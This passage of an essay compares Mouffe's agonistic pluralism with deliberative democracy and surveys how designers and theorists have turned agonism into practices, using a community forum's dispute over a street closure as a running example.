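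The boundary between adversaries and enemies is hard to apply because liberty and equality mean different things to different adversaries, so each side can accuse the other of having abandoned them. A driver might sincerely believe that closing the street denies disabled people equality, and therefore see the sixty residents as enemies of democracy. Mouffe presumably wouldn't agree, because the residents are offering an interpretation of equality, even if the driver thinks it's a poor one. But someone has to judge whether a view is a bad interpretation of equality or a rejection of it, and the people with the power to judge may be the ones under attack.

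In *Sich (nicht) geschlagen geben* (roughly, "admitting defeat, or not"), Liebsch asks whether a conflictual consensus requires people to renounce claims they regard as inalienable. Some of the drivers may see access to medicine as a right that no vote can take away. Mouffe's definition of an adversary doesn't oblige them to give up that claim, since they can keep fighting for it after losing. But they must accept, for now, an outcome they believe nobody had the authority to impose. That is harder to ask of someone who can't collect a prescription than of someone who lost an argument about wording.

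### Can an unreachable ideal still guide a discussion?

Followers of Habermas never expected to reach their ideal, so they can concede that every real discussion involves some power and still hold that some discussions are fairer than others. Similarly, no judge is perfectly impartial, but a court is fairer if it removes judges who own shares in a company involved in the case.

This answer would be sufficient if Mouffe had argued only that the ideal is out of reach, but she also claims that the obstacles to ideal discourse make discourse possible. The particular languages, habits and loyalties that keep people from reasoning as impartial selves also enable them to talk to each other and give them something to talk about. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that slippery ice has no friction, so conditions are in a sense ideal, but for that very reason nobody can walk on it.

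This works well against the demand for impartiality. If the forum asked the drivers to set aside their own situation and consider the street from everyone's point of view, they would have to leave out what they know best, such as how far a person in pain can walk from the nearest parking space. Losing that knowledge would make the discussion worse, even though it would come closer to the ideal of impartiality.

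The argument is weaker against the other conditions. A clerk's fear of the manager hinders free discussion and doesn't enable the clerk to speak. Someone could accept everything Mouffe says about forms of life and still want members to have equal chances to speak and to question the agenda, while recognizing that equal turns suit some people better than others.

Agonists also argue, according to Fossen, that claiming a rational consensus disempowers people in two ways. It hides the exclusions behind the agreement, and it brands those who still object as unreasonable. A driver who keeps objecting after a long and fair discussion may have a reason the others haven't understood or may just be stubborn, and a tired chair will be tempted to assume stubbornness. Deliberative procedures can partly guard against this, as the IETF's rule about unanswered objections does.

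### Erman's objection

The political theorist Eva Erman thinks that Mouffe has the relation between conflict and agreement backwards. In *What is wrong with agonistic pluralism?* (2009), which Boomsma explains in detail, she argues that people can't be in conflict unless they share some idea of what is at stake. The residents and the drivers must both understand what a closure is, which street it affects and roughly what the other side wants. Otherwise they would be talking past each other.

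This is a problem for Mouffe's distinction between enemies and adversaries, because she had written that adversaries share a "common symbolic space" and enemies don't. If every conflict takes place within a shared space, enemies have one too, and Erman doubts that anyone could tell when antagonism has turned into agonism. Erman then equates the shared space with deliberation, speech in which people make claims that others can accept or challenge, so conflict would depend on deliberation from the start.

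Boomsma defends Mouffe by arguing that understanding a conflict is different from agreeing on political principles. Two sides in a civil war may know what they are fighting over but lack the allegiance to common principles that would make each accept the other as a legitimate opponent. This reply seems to save the distinction, provided that Mouffe means a common *political* space, which she should have specified. It also casts doubt on Erman's last step, since a robber and a bank clerk understand each other, but it would be odd to say that they are deliberating.

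Mouffe's use of Wittgenstein makes the first part of Erman's objection hard for her to reject. If people need agreement in judgments before they can follow a procedure, they presumably also need it before they can disagree about one. She can accept this without giving up much, because this agreement lies in shared practices and nobody reached it by argument.

Another of Erman's objections may be more damaging. She argues that conflicts emerge and change as people interact, so nobody can know beforehand that a given conflict is permanent. She adds in *Conflict and Universal Moral Theory* that values conflict within people as well as between them. A resident may want a quiet street but also want a neighbor to be able to get to the pharmacy, and talking to a driver could change how much each matters to them. Mouffe also thinks identities can change, and she allows that adversaries sometimes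 stop disagreeing. Her thesis is that antagonism is always possible, and any particular dispute can still end. But this weaker thesis gives a designer no reason to assume at the start of a project that the participants won't come to agree.

Erman concludes from the dispute that societies need institutions for living with ethical conflicts if these can't be eradicated, but that investing in dialogue between cultures makes more sense if they can be reconciled. Since nobody knows in advance which conflicts will last, it would be rash to do only one.

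### What a consensus excludes, and how badly

Mouffe uses "exclusion" in at least two senses. When she writes about ending a deliberation, she means that the decision excludes other *possibilities*. Every decision does this, often harmlessly, since a summary that opens with traffic noise can't also open with the pharmacy. When she writes about "us" and "them", she means that *people* are excluded, which doesn't follow from rejecting some options. If all hundred members came to prefer the same opening sentence after an honest discussion, they might have rejected ninety-nine others, but it would be hard to name anyone they had excluded.

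Mouffe could answer that the forum leaves out people who don't use the website, or that members have learned to want what the forum makes it easy to want. She would often be right, but someone would still have to show it in this case by finding the missing people or the wishes that members had dropped.

Fossen raises a related difficulty. If power runs through all social relations, its presence in a particular consensus is no objection to that consensus. Critics need a way to tell legitimate exclusions from illegitimate ones, and the theory of power doesn't provide one. According to Fossen, Mouffe's real standard is a commitment to emancipation, a continuing effort to expose and reduce the harm that exclusions cause. Mouffe rejects forms of pluralism that celebrate every difference, because some differences are relations of subordination. Her standard is usable, and many deliberative democrats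 share it. Fossen therefore argues that agonists and deliberative democrats disagree much more about power and reason than about basic values.

*The Uneasy Alliance between Consensus and Democracy* (2015) proposes treating consensus as a matter of degree. Consensus can pressure people to assimilate and can push aside views that don't fit, but it also lets individuals will something in common. The article contends that agonists who reject consensus wholesale undermine the pluralism they want to promote. This criticism is only partly fair to Mouffe, because she requires agreement on liberty and equality and accepts temporary compromises. It is more effective against her habit of saying "every" and "always", which makes all agreements look equally suspect.

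If the forum's three groups each had their own reasons for accepting the rule about always mentioning access for disabled people, nobody would have to give up a conviction or talk like someone else. The drivers might also agree to drop the pharmacy from the summary, but only because the meeting has run to three hours and their neighbors have begun to sigh whenever one of them speaks. Both agreements are consensus in the sense that no one objects at the end. Mouffe's theory gives good reasons to look closely at the second, but describing the first in the same terms hides the difference between agreeing for one's own reasons and giving in to pressure, and the drivers need that distinction.

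### Other agonists

Political theorists who call themselves agonists don't all share Mouffe's view of conflict. In her later essay, she divides them into those who see the political as a space of freedom and common action and those who, like her, see it as a site of antagonism. She disagrees with two prominent American agonists, William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, who in her view leave open the possibility that politics could one day coincide completely with ethics. She is less optimistic because she thinks antagonism can be tamed but never eliminated.

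As Fossen presents her, Honig is interested in what she calls remainders, the people and claims that don't fit into any political arrangement. Her main example is punishment. Rawls justifies it as necessary for keeping just institutions stable. Honig objects that a complete justification makes law-abiding citizens complacent, since they no longer see anything troubling in what the state does on their behalf. Actual reasons for punishment mix vengeance, rehabilitation and self-preservation, and she thinks it is "never simply the right thing to do." She wants citizens to go on feeling that something was lost, so that they remain willing to question the practice, but she doesn't say that the state should stop punishing people.

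Connolly starts from identity. People depend on their differences from others for their sense of who they are, and their own identities contain conflicts too. In Connolly's view, contestation helps by keeping injuries from coming to seem natural or rationally justified. Mouffe would agree with most of this, but the difference in emphasis matters in practice. Someone running a project who followed Mouffe would ask whether the forum offers real alternatives with organized supporters. Someone who followed Honig would look for anyone who still has a grievance after the decision, even one person who belongs to no group.

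Fossen contrasts Mouffe, Honig and Connolly with David Owen, who draws on Nietzsche and values political contest because it improves the citizens who take part. On Owen's view, a long argument about the street could be worthwhile even if it changed nothing for the drivers, as long as the participants became more capable. That would probably not satisfy the drivers. The other three promise them more, since they expect contestation to reduce exclusion and the harm it does. But Fossen also cites Monique Deveaux's complaint that agonists have said little about exactly how it would do so.

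## How designers turned agonism into a way of working

Mouffe wants institutions in which adversaries can confront each other, but she doesn't describe a meeting, a website or a form that would let them do it. Since about 2010, some designers have tried to work out what agonistic versions of these things would look like. Some make objects meant to provoke an argument. Others organize people who already disagree and treat the design process as the place where they argue.

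### A clearer ballot and a map of prisoners' homes

Carl DiSalvo's *Adversarial Design* (2012) starts from Mouffe's distinction between the institutions of politics and the conflict she calls the political. Design for politics makes those institutions work better. His example is the American Institute of Graphic Arts' Design for Democracy program, which redesigned ballots, polling-place signs and training materials for poll workers.

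Political design exposes or challenges an arrangement of power. DiSalvo's example is Million Dollar Blocks, which Laura Kurgan developed at Columbia University. Crime maps usually show where crimes happen, but Kurgan's team mapped prisoners' home addresses in Phoenix, Wichita, New Orleans and New York. They found single city blocks where the government was spending more than a million dollars a year to imprison residents. Anyone who looks at the maps is likely to wonder what else that money could have done for the block, though the maps don't propose a policy.

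DiSalvo calls work like the ballot program imperative, but not political in the agonistic sense. The line is probably less clear than that. As *Democracy is a Design Problem* recounts, a usable ballot in the United States used to mean one that the voting system could reliably count. That changed after Palm Beach County, Florida, used its confusing "butterfly ballot" in the 2000 presidential election. Until then, the layout had looked like a technical detail, so anyone who argued that it could deprive people of their votes was exposing a use of power that had come to look neutral. That is very nearly how DiSalvo defines political design. The distinction seems to apply better to what people are doing with a design than to the design itself.

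In the forum, DiSalvo would call a clearer form for voting on the assistant's instructions "design for politics", and a map of how far each disabled driver would have to walk to the pharmacy "political design". The map would annoy some residents, but DiSalvo wouldn't count that against it.

DiSalvo also extends the idea of an adversary from people, as Mouffe used it, to objects. He calls an object adversarial when its design expresses dissent or helps people dispute something. Mouffe's definition also requires adversaries to accept each other's right to speak. An object can't do that, so the people around it have to. Warren Sack wrote this requirement into the rules of *Agonistics: A Language Game* (2004), in which players post messages to an online forum and gain standing when others take up their ideas. A controversial post can help, but a player who drives everyone else away loses standing,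 so even a selfish player has a reason to keep opponents talking.

### Three tactics

DiSalvo's first tactic, revealing hegemony, is to document who influences whom, and how, so that people can dispute that influence. Exxon Secrets, which Josh On made for Greenpeace USA in 2004, is an interactive diagram of the money that the ExxonMobil Foundation gave to researchers, lobbyists and organizations that questioned climate change. Users pick a person or an organization and expand the diagram link by link. Each one has a panel with background, notable quotations and a timeline of funding, and users can compare the networks that formed around two separate attacks on climate legislation. The diagram makes its opposition clear by showing the funded institutions as government buildings with dollar signs that grow with the payments. Users can also go directly from the diagram to a Greenpeace campaign.

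Social scientists who draw such networks try to avoid loaded pictures. DiSalvo replies that neutrality is impossible and that "bias is required to do the work of agonism." This is a convincing defense of the dollar signs, but it doesn't justify exaggerating the payments, and ExxonMobil would be right to complain about a diagram that did. An adversarial design needs records that its opponents can check, perhaps more than a neutral one does.

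The second tactic, reconfiguring the remainder, extends Honig's idea of remainders to what designers leave out of a product, and makes what was left out the main feature. DiSalvo's target is PARO, a robot baby seal that its makers sell as a therapeutic companion. It has soft antibacterial fur and learns to repeat whatever it was doing just before someone stroked it. Its designers removed nearly everything that might make it feel odd to seek comfort from a machine.

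Kelly Dobson's Blendie, a kitchen blender with a microphone and software that detects the pitch of a voice, makes the companionable machine odd again. To make it run, a person has to growl like a motor, and the blender then spins at the speed that produces the same pitch. Blendie has no named opponent, but it goes against designers' assumption that a companionable machine should be soothing and easy to accept. It is much less obvious what to do after using Blendie than after using Exxon Secrets. A person might leave with a question that DiSalvo takes from Sherry Turkle, who has studied PARO: do plans to give such robots to children and old people make us less likely to look for other ways to care for them? That is a good question, but Honig's remainders include people with grievances, and Blendie doesn't give anyone in a nursing home a say. When the remainder is treated as a feeling such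 as unease, those people can easily be left out again.

The third tactic is articulating collectives. Laclau and Mouffe use "articulation" for linking elements in a way that changes what each one is, and engineers use it for a joint that lets connected parts move. DiSalvo means both, and his collectives include things as well as people. Spore 1.1, which Douglas Easterly and Matthew Kenyon made in 2004, links a rubber tree to Home Depot, the chain store that sold it with a one-year guarantee. Each week a computer checks the company's share price and waters the tree only if the shares have done well. If they do badly for long enough, the tree dies, and the owner takes it back to the store for a free replacement.

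A viewer can trace the connection from the stock market to a dying plant, and the owner can involve the company by using the guarantee. It is hard to say whom the piece opposes. DiSalvo thinks assigning it a single political stance would be a mistake, and he counts this openness in its favor. A critic might object that a contest needs identifiable sides. Usman Haque's Natural Fuse (2009) fits the tactic better. It uses networked houseplants as carbon sinks to regulate a limited supply of electricity. Each participant decides how much to use, which affects the others, so they have at least a small conflict of interest.

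### When the audience already agrees

Most people who visit a Greenpeace website or an exhibition of talking blenders probably sympathize with what they find there. If so, the object hasn't contested anything. Nicholas Knouf's MAICgregator (2009), one of DiSalvo's examples, illustrates the problem. It is a browser extension that inserts news about military research funding into a university's web pages, sometimes so smoothly that it looks like the original content. DiSalvo values the way it reveals the university's connection to the military on the university's own pages. But only people who have installed the extension see the news, so a university president who hasn't installed it will see the usual page.

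DiSalvo gives part of an answer when he warns against "simplistic forms of demystification". People already know that interest groups pay for election campaigns, so a design that only shows this adds nothing. Useful designs record the particulars. He also points out that Exxon Secrets served people who were already engaged and wanted to know more, as well as newcomers it might draw in.

This is a reasonable defense of Exxon Secrets. A campaigner who already believes that an oil company funds climate skeptics may still lack the name, amount and year that would embarrass a witness at a hearing. Sympathetic viewers could then use these details to argue with opponents. But the defense depends on viewers doing so, and DiSalvo's discussion of the diagram covers what users could do with it, not what they did.

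The defense is weaker for Blendie and Spore 1.1, which offer no particulars that people could take elsewhere. In the Domus interview *How can design contribute to democracy?*, DiSalvo suggests that design can help people examine a problem without solving it, and that others can use it as a device for research. That modest aim may suit Blendie, a blender, but the drivers would presumably want more than an examination of their problem.

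Bødker and Kyng are harsher. They ask whether participation that serves some form of artistic expression helps "people ask questions or just find comfort", and they doubt that it does the former.

### The design process as an assembly

The second way of working begins with the people who would take the argument to an opponent. It also rests on a different idea of how objects are political. In 1980 the philosopher Langdon Winner argued that designers can build power into artifacts. His best-known example was a set of highway bridges near New York. He said Robert Moses had made them too low for buses in order to keep Black residents, who depended on public transportation, away from the beaches. Critics answered that the bridges hadn't blocked every route. The sociologist Bruno Latour shifted attention away from the designer's intention. In a passage that DiSalvo quotes, Latour writes that each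 object gathers a different assembly of people with a stake in it, and gives them "new occasions to passionately differ and dispute." On this view, the parking spaces outside the pharmacy are political because of who turns up when the city proposes to remove them, and different people may turn up in ten years.

In ancient Nordic and Germanic societies, a "thing" was an assembly where people dealt with disputes. Ehn and several colleagues used this meaning to bring agonism into design. *Provocation, Conflict, and Appropriation* (Hansson, Forlano and colleagues, 2018) explains that they see a design project as a thing in this sense, a gathering of people and materials that can accommodate conflict. A mock-up in such a project is both a draft of the product and something to argue over.

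An assembly often ends when the grant does. Designers propose infrastructuring as a remedy, which means building lasting relationships, venues and resources that let people raise issues, including unforeseen ones, rather than running one bounded project. Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren connected it with their work in Malmö. According to Hansson and colleagues, it requires a long-term commitment to the publics that designers help to develop. They use "public" in John Dewey's sense, for people who realize that something affects them collectively and have the means to communicate about it. The forum's ten drivers may not be a public yet, if each has treated parking as a private nuisance. A designer could practice infrastructuring here without designing a screen, by giving the drivers a regular meeting, a shared record of the trips they had to abandon and a contact at the city.

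Much of this work is unglamorous. In FabLab@school.dk, a Danish digital fabrication project that Bødker and Kyng describe, the researchers did a great deal of it before, between and after the workshops, dealing with parents, teachers, local politicians and national officials. Ten schools set up their own fabrication laboratories in the first two years, and the researchers later worked on a new national elective course.

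Hansson and colleagues add that whoever creates a public also sets norms for who belongs to it, a difficulty Mouffe would recognize. If the designer invites "disabled drivers", for example, disabled residents who take the bus may reasonably decide not to come.

Objects and assemblies differ in who gets to speak. Exxon Secrets presents the view of On and Greenpeace, and users choose which part of it to look at, but the people it depicts cannot reply in it. In an assembly, the participants speak for themselves and may say things that ruin the design. Somebody also has to keep convening an assembly for it to last, while an object can circulate for years without its maker.

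The two approaches also have different criteria for success. DiSalvo's objects succeed if people recognize an issue and gain new terms or evidence for disputing it, while infrastructuring succeeds if people can raise their next issue without the designer. Either can succeed whether or not the drivers can get to the pharmacy.

Designers can do both kinds of work. DiSalvo, who co-wrote *Provocation, Conflict, and Appropriation*, told Domus that his newer projects with communities were more concerned with process.

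### Can an algorithm be agonistic?

In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Kate Crawford (2016) asks this about the software that ranks posts, search results and products. At first sight, the answer is no, because the software chooses between competing items and shows only a tidy result. Amazon, for example, tells customers which books other people bought together, but not whether those people loved or hated them.

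Crawford's most troubling example is Reddit after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Users voted up a false theory that a missing student was one of the bombers, and news organizations repeated it. Others had objected in the same discussion, some angrily, but anyone judging by the votes would have thought Reddit's users agreed. The forum's assistant could mislead people in a similar way, with less at stake, if it reported the most popular view of the closure and left out the argument about it.

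Crawford answers by looking beyond the calculation to the people around it, such as the engineers who argue over the design and the users who try to outwit it. In this view, algorithms are always part of a contest. That's true, but it makes the label "agonistic" too broad, because people would still fight over a system that ignored every complaint. She also counts trolls and hackers among the key players in an agonistic system. In 2009, members of the online community 4chan used automated votes to put its founder at the top of *Time* magazine's poll of influential people, and arranged the leading names so that their first letters spelled out a message. Adversaries in Mouffe's sense accept shared procedures, so people who rig a poll presumably don't qualify.

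Crawford's practical proposal is more useful than the wider definition. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each article and a page where editors argue about it. Crawford suggests that YouTube and Facebook could do the same for disputed content, so that a public record of the dispute remains when they remove a video. She thinks this is more promising than asking companies to publish their algorithms. They would refuse because they fear losing their competitive edge and helping people game the system, and a full description would be too long for anyone to read.

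In the forum, each summary could link to a page with its earlier wordings and the drivers' objections. A newcomer would then see that the "balanced" version had won a dispute. But nobody would have to answer the drivers, and on a large platform the record of one dispute could easily get lost among millions.

### Taking sides

Bødker and Kyng think that agonism has made designers too comfortable. In their view, it has shifted attention from deep conflicts between the haves and the have-nots to processes that leave room for differences, in which the designer takes no side. They suspect that agonism caught on partly because this kind of politics is acceptable inside a company. The criticism applies better to assemblies than to objects, since an object like Exxon Secrets is clearly not neutral. It also applies better to designers than to Mouffe, because the adversaries in her theory want to replace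 the existing arrangement.

Bødker and Kyng would like researchers to be activists as well. A project should address a change that threatens to make people's lives worse, and the researchers should openly join those people in working toward a shared vision of something better. The partners should drive more of the work as it goes on. Bødker and Kyng also want prototypes that people can use every day, because mock-ups never become part of daily life. They acknowledge that opponents may use the activism to discredit the research, and that long engagements are hard to fund when universities reward publications.

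Activist researchers also need allies. The first union projects hardly had to look for any, because they already had strong unions and supportive universities. Bødker and Kyng contrast this with 4S, a Danish foundation that began in 2013 to govern open-source software for telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance. The people behind it feared that managers would use telemedicine as one more way to cut costs and control health care. They set up forums for health workers and, to a smaller degree, patient organizations. They also built ties with hospital owners, government agencies and private companies, and worked out ways for firms to earn money from open code. One company then used the code to build closed versions with extra features and contributed nothing back. Public authorities began arguing again about open and closed software, and members of the health forums demanded more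 democratic control.

Taking sides is harder when more than two groups disagree. A researcher in the forum might well side with the drivers, who are few and have the most to lose. But some shopkeepers fear for their livelihoods, and some residents want a street their children can cross. If the researcher also helps to configure the assistant, those groups may stop trusting its information about the closure. Hansson and colleagues mention a suggestion from Tanja Rosenqvist's work on wastewater in Indonesia that activist designers should make their agendas explicit. That would at least let the residents direct their objections to the researcher, though it might not restore their trust.

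The 4S alliance also depended on agreement. According to Bødker and Kyng, its different partners stayed together because they saw the prospect of a different way to pay for software that would leave more money for health care. They could agree on that outcome for different reasons, much as Sunstein describes. A hospital owner who joins to save money and a nurse who joins to gain a say in treatment can work together for a long time, but the nurse may have to keep quiet about staffing.

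## Positions that combine agreement with lasting disagreement

A hospital owner and a nurse can support the same software for different reasons. People who want opposite outcomes can sometimes still agree that the other side's concerns belong in the discussion. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus, which means agreeing on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate without agreeing on which should win. They hope it can satisfy both people who prize consensus and people who distrust it.

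### Three kinds of meta-consensus

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. Some people wanted to keep it open because an isolated community needed access. Others wanted to close it because they put the forest first and believed the road was damaging it. A third group also put the forest first but wanted the road open because they thought tourism would make more people care about the region. The second and third groups therefore shared a value but disagreed about the road, while the first and third agreed about the road despite having different priorities. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that values, beliefs and preferences need separate treatment, and they describe a meta-consensus for each.

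Normative meta-consensus is agreement that a value is legitimate. It came easily on the Bloomfield Track, where nobody was hostile to either the forest or the community. It was harder to reach in Colorado, where a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians saw it as entirely a moral one. After a long series of meetings, the group agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities whose members held "a range of moral perspectives". It recommended moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Neither side had converted the other, and when a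 later discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to become a heated argument, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

Dryzek and Niemeyer draw seven tests from agonist writers for whether a value should be admitted to a meta-consensus, and they think the Colorado agreement passed three. One of the three is that nobody's values may subordinate other people. Their judgment on this test seems generous. The written agreement may have passed, but they also report that the Christian participants still thought the state should deny gay people legal protection, so some of the people who accepted the agreement held values that would fail the test.

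Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that a disputed belief is credible and relevant. People who live near toxic pollution may report illnesses that epidemiological studies don't confirm, either because the residents are mistaken or because the community is too small to provide the statistical evidence the studies require. If each side accepts that the other's belief is reasonable, they can stop ridiculing each other's methods and discuss what precautions to take while the question is open. The forum's drivers might describe giving up trips to the pharmacy, while the city's count shows free parking spaces nearby. Both could be right, because the count would miss anyone who had stopped coming.

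Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude claims whose only support is research that partisans paid for or carried out. Residents who live near pollution are partisans too, but they start from cases of illness, whereas a company that funds studies to protect its profits starts from that interest and looks for evidence to support it. The distinction is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce in a meeting where each side says it started from the evidence.

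Preference meta-consensus is agreement on what the options are and how they relate to one another. Its value is easiest to see in a vote. Suppose three jurors rank three plans for the track as follows:

| Juror | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seal it | Lay gravel | Close it |
| B | Lay gravel | Close it | Seal it |
| C | Close it | Seal it | Lay gravel |

Sealing beats gravel by two votes to one, gravel beats closing, and closing beats sealing, so whoever decides the order of the votes can produce any result. This cycle arises because juror C prefers both extremes to the middle option. If all three jurors thought the question was how much access the road should allow, C would presumably rank gravel above sealing, and gravel would beat both alternatives, though the jurors would still have three different favorites. Their rankings would be single-peaked,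 meaning the options can be arranged in one order so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite. The economist Duncan Black showed that such cycles do not occur when rankings are single-peaked.

A citizens' jury of twelve discussed five options for the track. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven favored closure. Claims that any open road would keep bringing development into the forest had gained credibility, though they were still disputed. The jurors came to see the main choice as one between closing the track and all the other options, but they still disagreed about which to choose. In a short note on meta-consensus, Dryzek writes that it makes a collective decision more tractable "no matter how decisions get made". A group that reaches meta-consensus therefore still needs a way of making the decision.

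### What an agonist would still object to

Dryzek and Niemeyer note that Mouffe's conflictual consensus already looks like a normative meta-consensus, and they concede that every meta-consensus excludes something. They and the agonists still disagree about how open the boundary of legitimate values should stay. Agonists would treat any such boundary as provisional. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept this for conflicts of identity but call it "a poor general principle", because they want democracy to produce decisions.

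An agonist could answer with one of Dryzek and Niemeyer's own cases. When Australians debated becoming a republic, monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in portraying the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Preferences lined up neatly from elitist to non-elitist. After a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discussed the question, they lined up just as neatly from republican to monarchist. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that political leaders had manufactured the earlier line-up. If they are right, a group's options can look orderly because somebody powerful chose the question. They therefore prefer a meta-consensus reached through relatively uncoerced discussion. An agonist would doubt that anyone can certify a discussion as uncoerced, and would want a standing right to challenge the framing. The Bloomfield jury's framing is also open to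 challenge, because it treated four quite different ways of keeping the road open as a single option, based on a belief that was still in dispute.

The stronger side may also give up very little by granting recognition. The forum's residents could sincerely accept that access for disabled people is a legitimate value, that the drivers' reports are credible and that a parking bay is a real option, and then outvote the drivers every year. Dryzek and Niemeyer expect recognition to encourage a creative search for outcomes that respect everybody's basic values, and in Colorado it apparently did. But they don't claim the search will always succeed, and meta-consensus gives the drivers no power to insist on it.

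However, Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that activists against racial discrimination would have weakened their cause if they had accepted racist values as legitimate too early. Agonists would say that deciding which values to refuse is a political fight, and that calling the result a consensus hides who won.

### Arguing in one place and deciding in another

In *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies* (2005), Dryzek had already written about societies where one group can assert its identity only by denying another's. He rejects two ways of dealing with them. Mouffe's approach brings the conflict and its passions into democratic politics. Under consociational democracy, the leaders of each group share power and keep divisive questions out of public argument. Dryzek calls this second approach "analgesia" (pain relief) in his subtitle.

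Dryzek instead proposes loosening the connection between arguing and deciding. The groups share power in a state with limited sovereignty, while the heated argument takes place in a public sphere at some distance from the state, partly across national borders. People can then attack each other's claims without every exchange becoming a contest over who rules the country.

In the forum, members might argue about the street on a discussion page with no vote pending, while a small committee with a resident, a shopkeeper and a driver settles the assistant's wording. A driver could say on the page that a parking bay around the corner might be good enough, without the committee treating the remark as a concession that evening. This is an advantage because people tend to explore an idea more freely when nobody can hold them to it.

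The committee could also ignore the page. Mouffe would probably add that an argument is no longer political when no power is at stake. The separation seems most useful where an open fight for control would be dangerous and decision-makers must at least explain what they made of the discussion. In the forum, the lack of explanation from decision-makers is a much bigger problem than the danger of an open fight.

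### Agonism as a stage of deliberation

Knops denies that anyone has to choose between the two theories. He thinks agonism describes one stage of deliberation, provided Mouffe gives up her claim that a universal rational consensus is impossible even in principle. She defends that claim with reasons meant to convince everyone, and Knops calls this a performative contradiction because arguing in this way presupposes that such a consensus is possible. The charge has the same weakness as Apel's similar argument about people who say fair discussion is impossible. Someone can offer reasons to everyone without supposing that everyone will accept them, and people who all agreed with Mouffe's theory could still disagree about how to run a country.

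Knops also argues that if Mouffe allows some agreements to be less partial than others, she must allow that a least partial agreement is conceivable, and that this would be a universal consensus. This doesn't follow, because a series can keep decreasing without having a smallest member, as the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Comparing agreements is still useful, though, since a designer can tell that one wording leaves out fewer people than another without knowing whether a perfect wording exists.

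Knops bases his constructive account on Wittgenstein, as Mouffe does hers. Person A says something to person B and expects a certain response. When B responds differently, A learns how B's view of the world differs and tries again, until A can predict what B will say. For Knops, B's unexpected "no" is the agonistic moment, and deliberation includes both that moment and their search afterward for a framework with room for both views.

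Knops treats mutual prediction and agreement as the same aim, but the residents may be able to recite the drivers' case word for word and still want the street closed. Some disputes rest on misunderstanding, and his procedure should help with those, but Mouffe was writing about disputes that continue even when each side understands the other.

Knops's argument about hegemony holds up better. To show that a consensus is hegemonic, somebody has to find the people whom the accepted view doesn't fit and work out how it fails them, which involves talking to them. Knops also gives the passions a role in this. People who have long been dominated may first express a grievance in anger, partly because the calmer vocabulary belongs to the dominant group. He thinks deliberative theorists should pay more attention to such moments.

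Gürsözlü, whose defense of Mouffe prompted Knops's reply, calls the proposal an attempt to absorb agonism into deliberation. The complaint is partly justified, because Knops's terms require agonists to give up their central claim and deliberative theorists to give up nothing comparable. Knops also equates the agonist idea that every settlement is contingent with the deliberative idea that every claim is fallible, but the two ideas have different consequences. A group that thinks its decisions are fallible will reopen one when somebody shows that it was a mistake, whereas a group that thinks they are contingent will reopen one even if nobody has shown this, because it ruled out another defensible choice.

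### How a contest ends

Critics say that agonists can't explain how decisions get made in the first place, before anyone can reopen them. Weinstock, a philosopher who defends compromise, thinks agonism is a theory of democratic procedures and has no account of decision-making. Lowndes and Paxton (2018), in *Can agonism be institutionalised?*, collect similar complaints, including one critic's verdict that Mouffe's and Connolly's ideas about institutions are "frustratingly shallow". Lowndes and Paxton suspect that the problem goes deeper than neglect, because agonists want every arrangement to remain open to challenge and any institution limits challenge to some degree.

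Disagreements can end in compromise, but agonists tend to distrust it because they fear that it disguises divisions and discourages political passion. Westphal's *Agonistic Compromise* argues that compromise needn't do either and can serve agonistic aims under some conditions, but that under others it may be better to refuse concessions and keep competing. Weinstock adds that the parties should be open about their deepest convictions, since otherwise they can't measure what each is giving up. That requirement ought to appeal to agonists, whereas Rawls would have kept many of those convictions out of arguments about basic justice.

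Lowndes and Paxton look for endings in institutions that already exist, and sort them under three models of agonism.

The perfectionist model comes from Owen's idea of contest as self-improvement. Citizens argue about values, rank them together, and try to outdo one another in the quality of their judgment. Lowndes and Paxton see a resemblance to participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents ranked spending priorities and had a say in the rules of the process, and the result was binding.

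The adversarial model comes from Mouffe. Lowndes and Paxton suggest combining a referendum, which forces people to take sides, with a citizens' assembly like the one in British Columbia in 2004, where 161 people learned about electoral reform, discussed it and voted. They would change the assembly to give more room to personal and emotional accounts and less to experts, and require it to be open about whose voices the discussion or the decision left out. A referendum alone can make divisions worse. Lowndes and Paxton attribute the bitterness after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union partly to a lack of good information about both sides' arguments and of places where people could disagree respectfully.

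The inclusive model draws on Connolly and on James Tully, whose motto is "always listen to the other side". It aims for respect between people whose identities clash, with each side admitting that its convictions are open to dispute. Truth and reconciliation commissions come closest to this model, because participants tell and hear personal stories from different sides of a conflict.

Participatory budgeting and referendums can produce a decision, but a hearing modeled on a truth commission might help people understand the drivers without getting the drivers any closer to the pharmacy. Lowndes and Paxton also borrow all these institutions from elsewhere. Deliberative democrats claim citizens' assemblies as their own, and a resemblance to Owen's philosophy doesn't show that Porto Alegre worked for the reasons Owen gives.

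### Five features of an agonistic design process

Lowndes and Paxton accept that adding agonistic projects to ordinary politics won't be enough, so they turn to how people design institutions. They want that process to have five features.

- **Processual.** The discussion of which values an institution serves matters as much as the institution that comes out of it.
- **Collective.** Many kinds of people take part, with help from random selection and payment. They might vote yes or no on some questions and rank several options on others.
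- **Contextual.** Designers work with local habits and improvised fixes, and don't import a "best practice" from somewhere else.
- **Contestable.** People can challenge the new arrangement as well as the old one. Short election cycles and frequent rotation of leaders make this easier.
- **Provisional.** Nobody expects a final version, and temporary experiments are welcome even when no larger program will follow.

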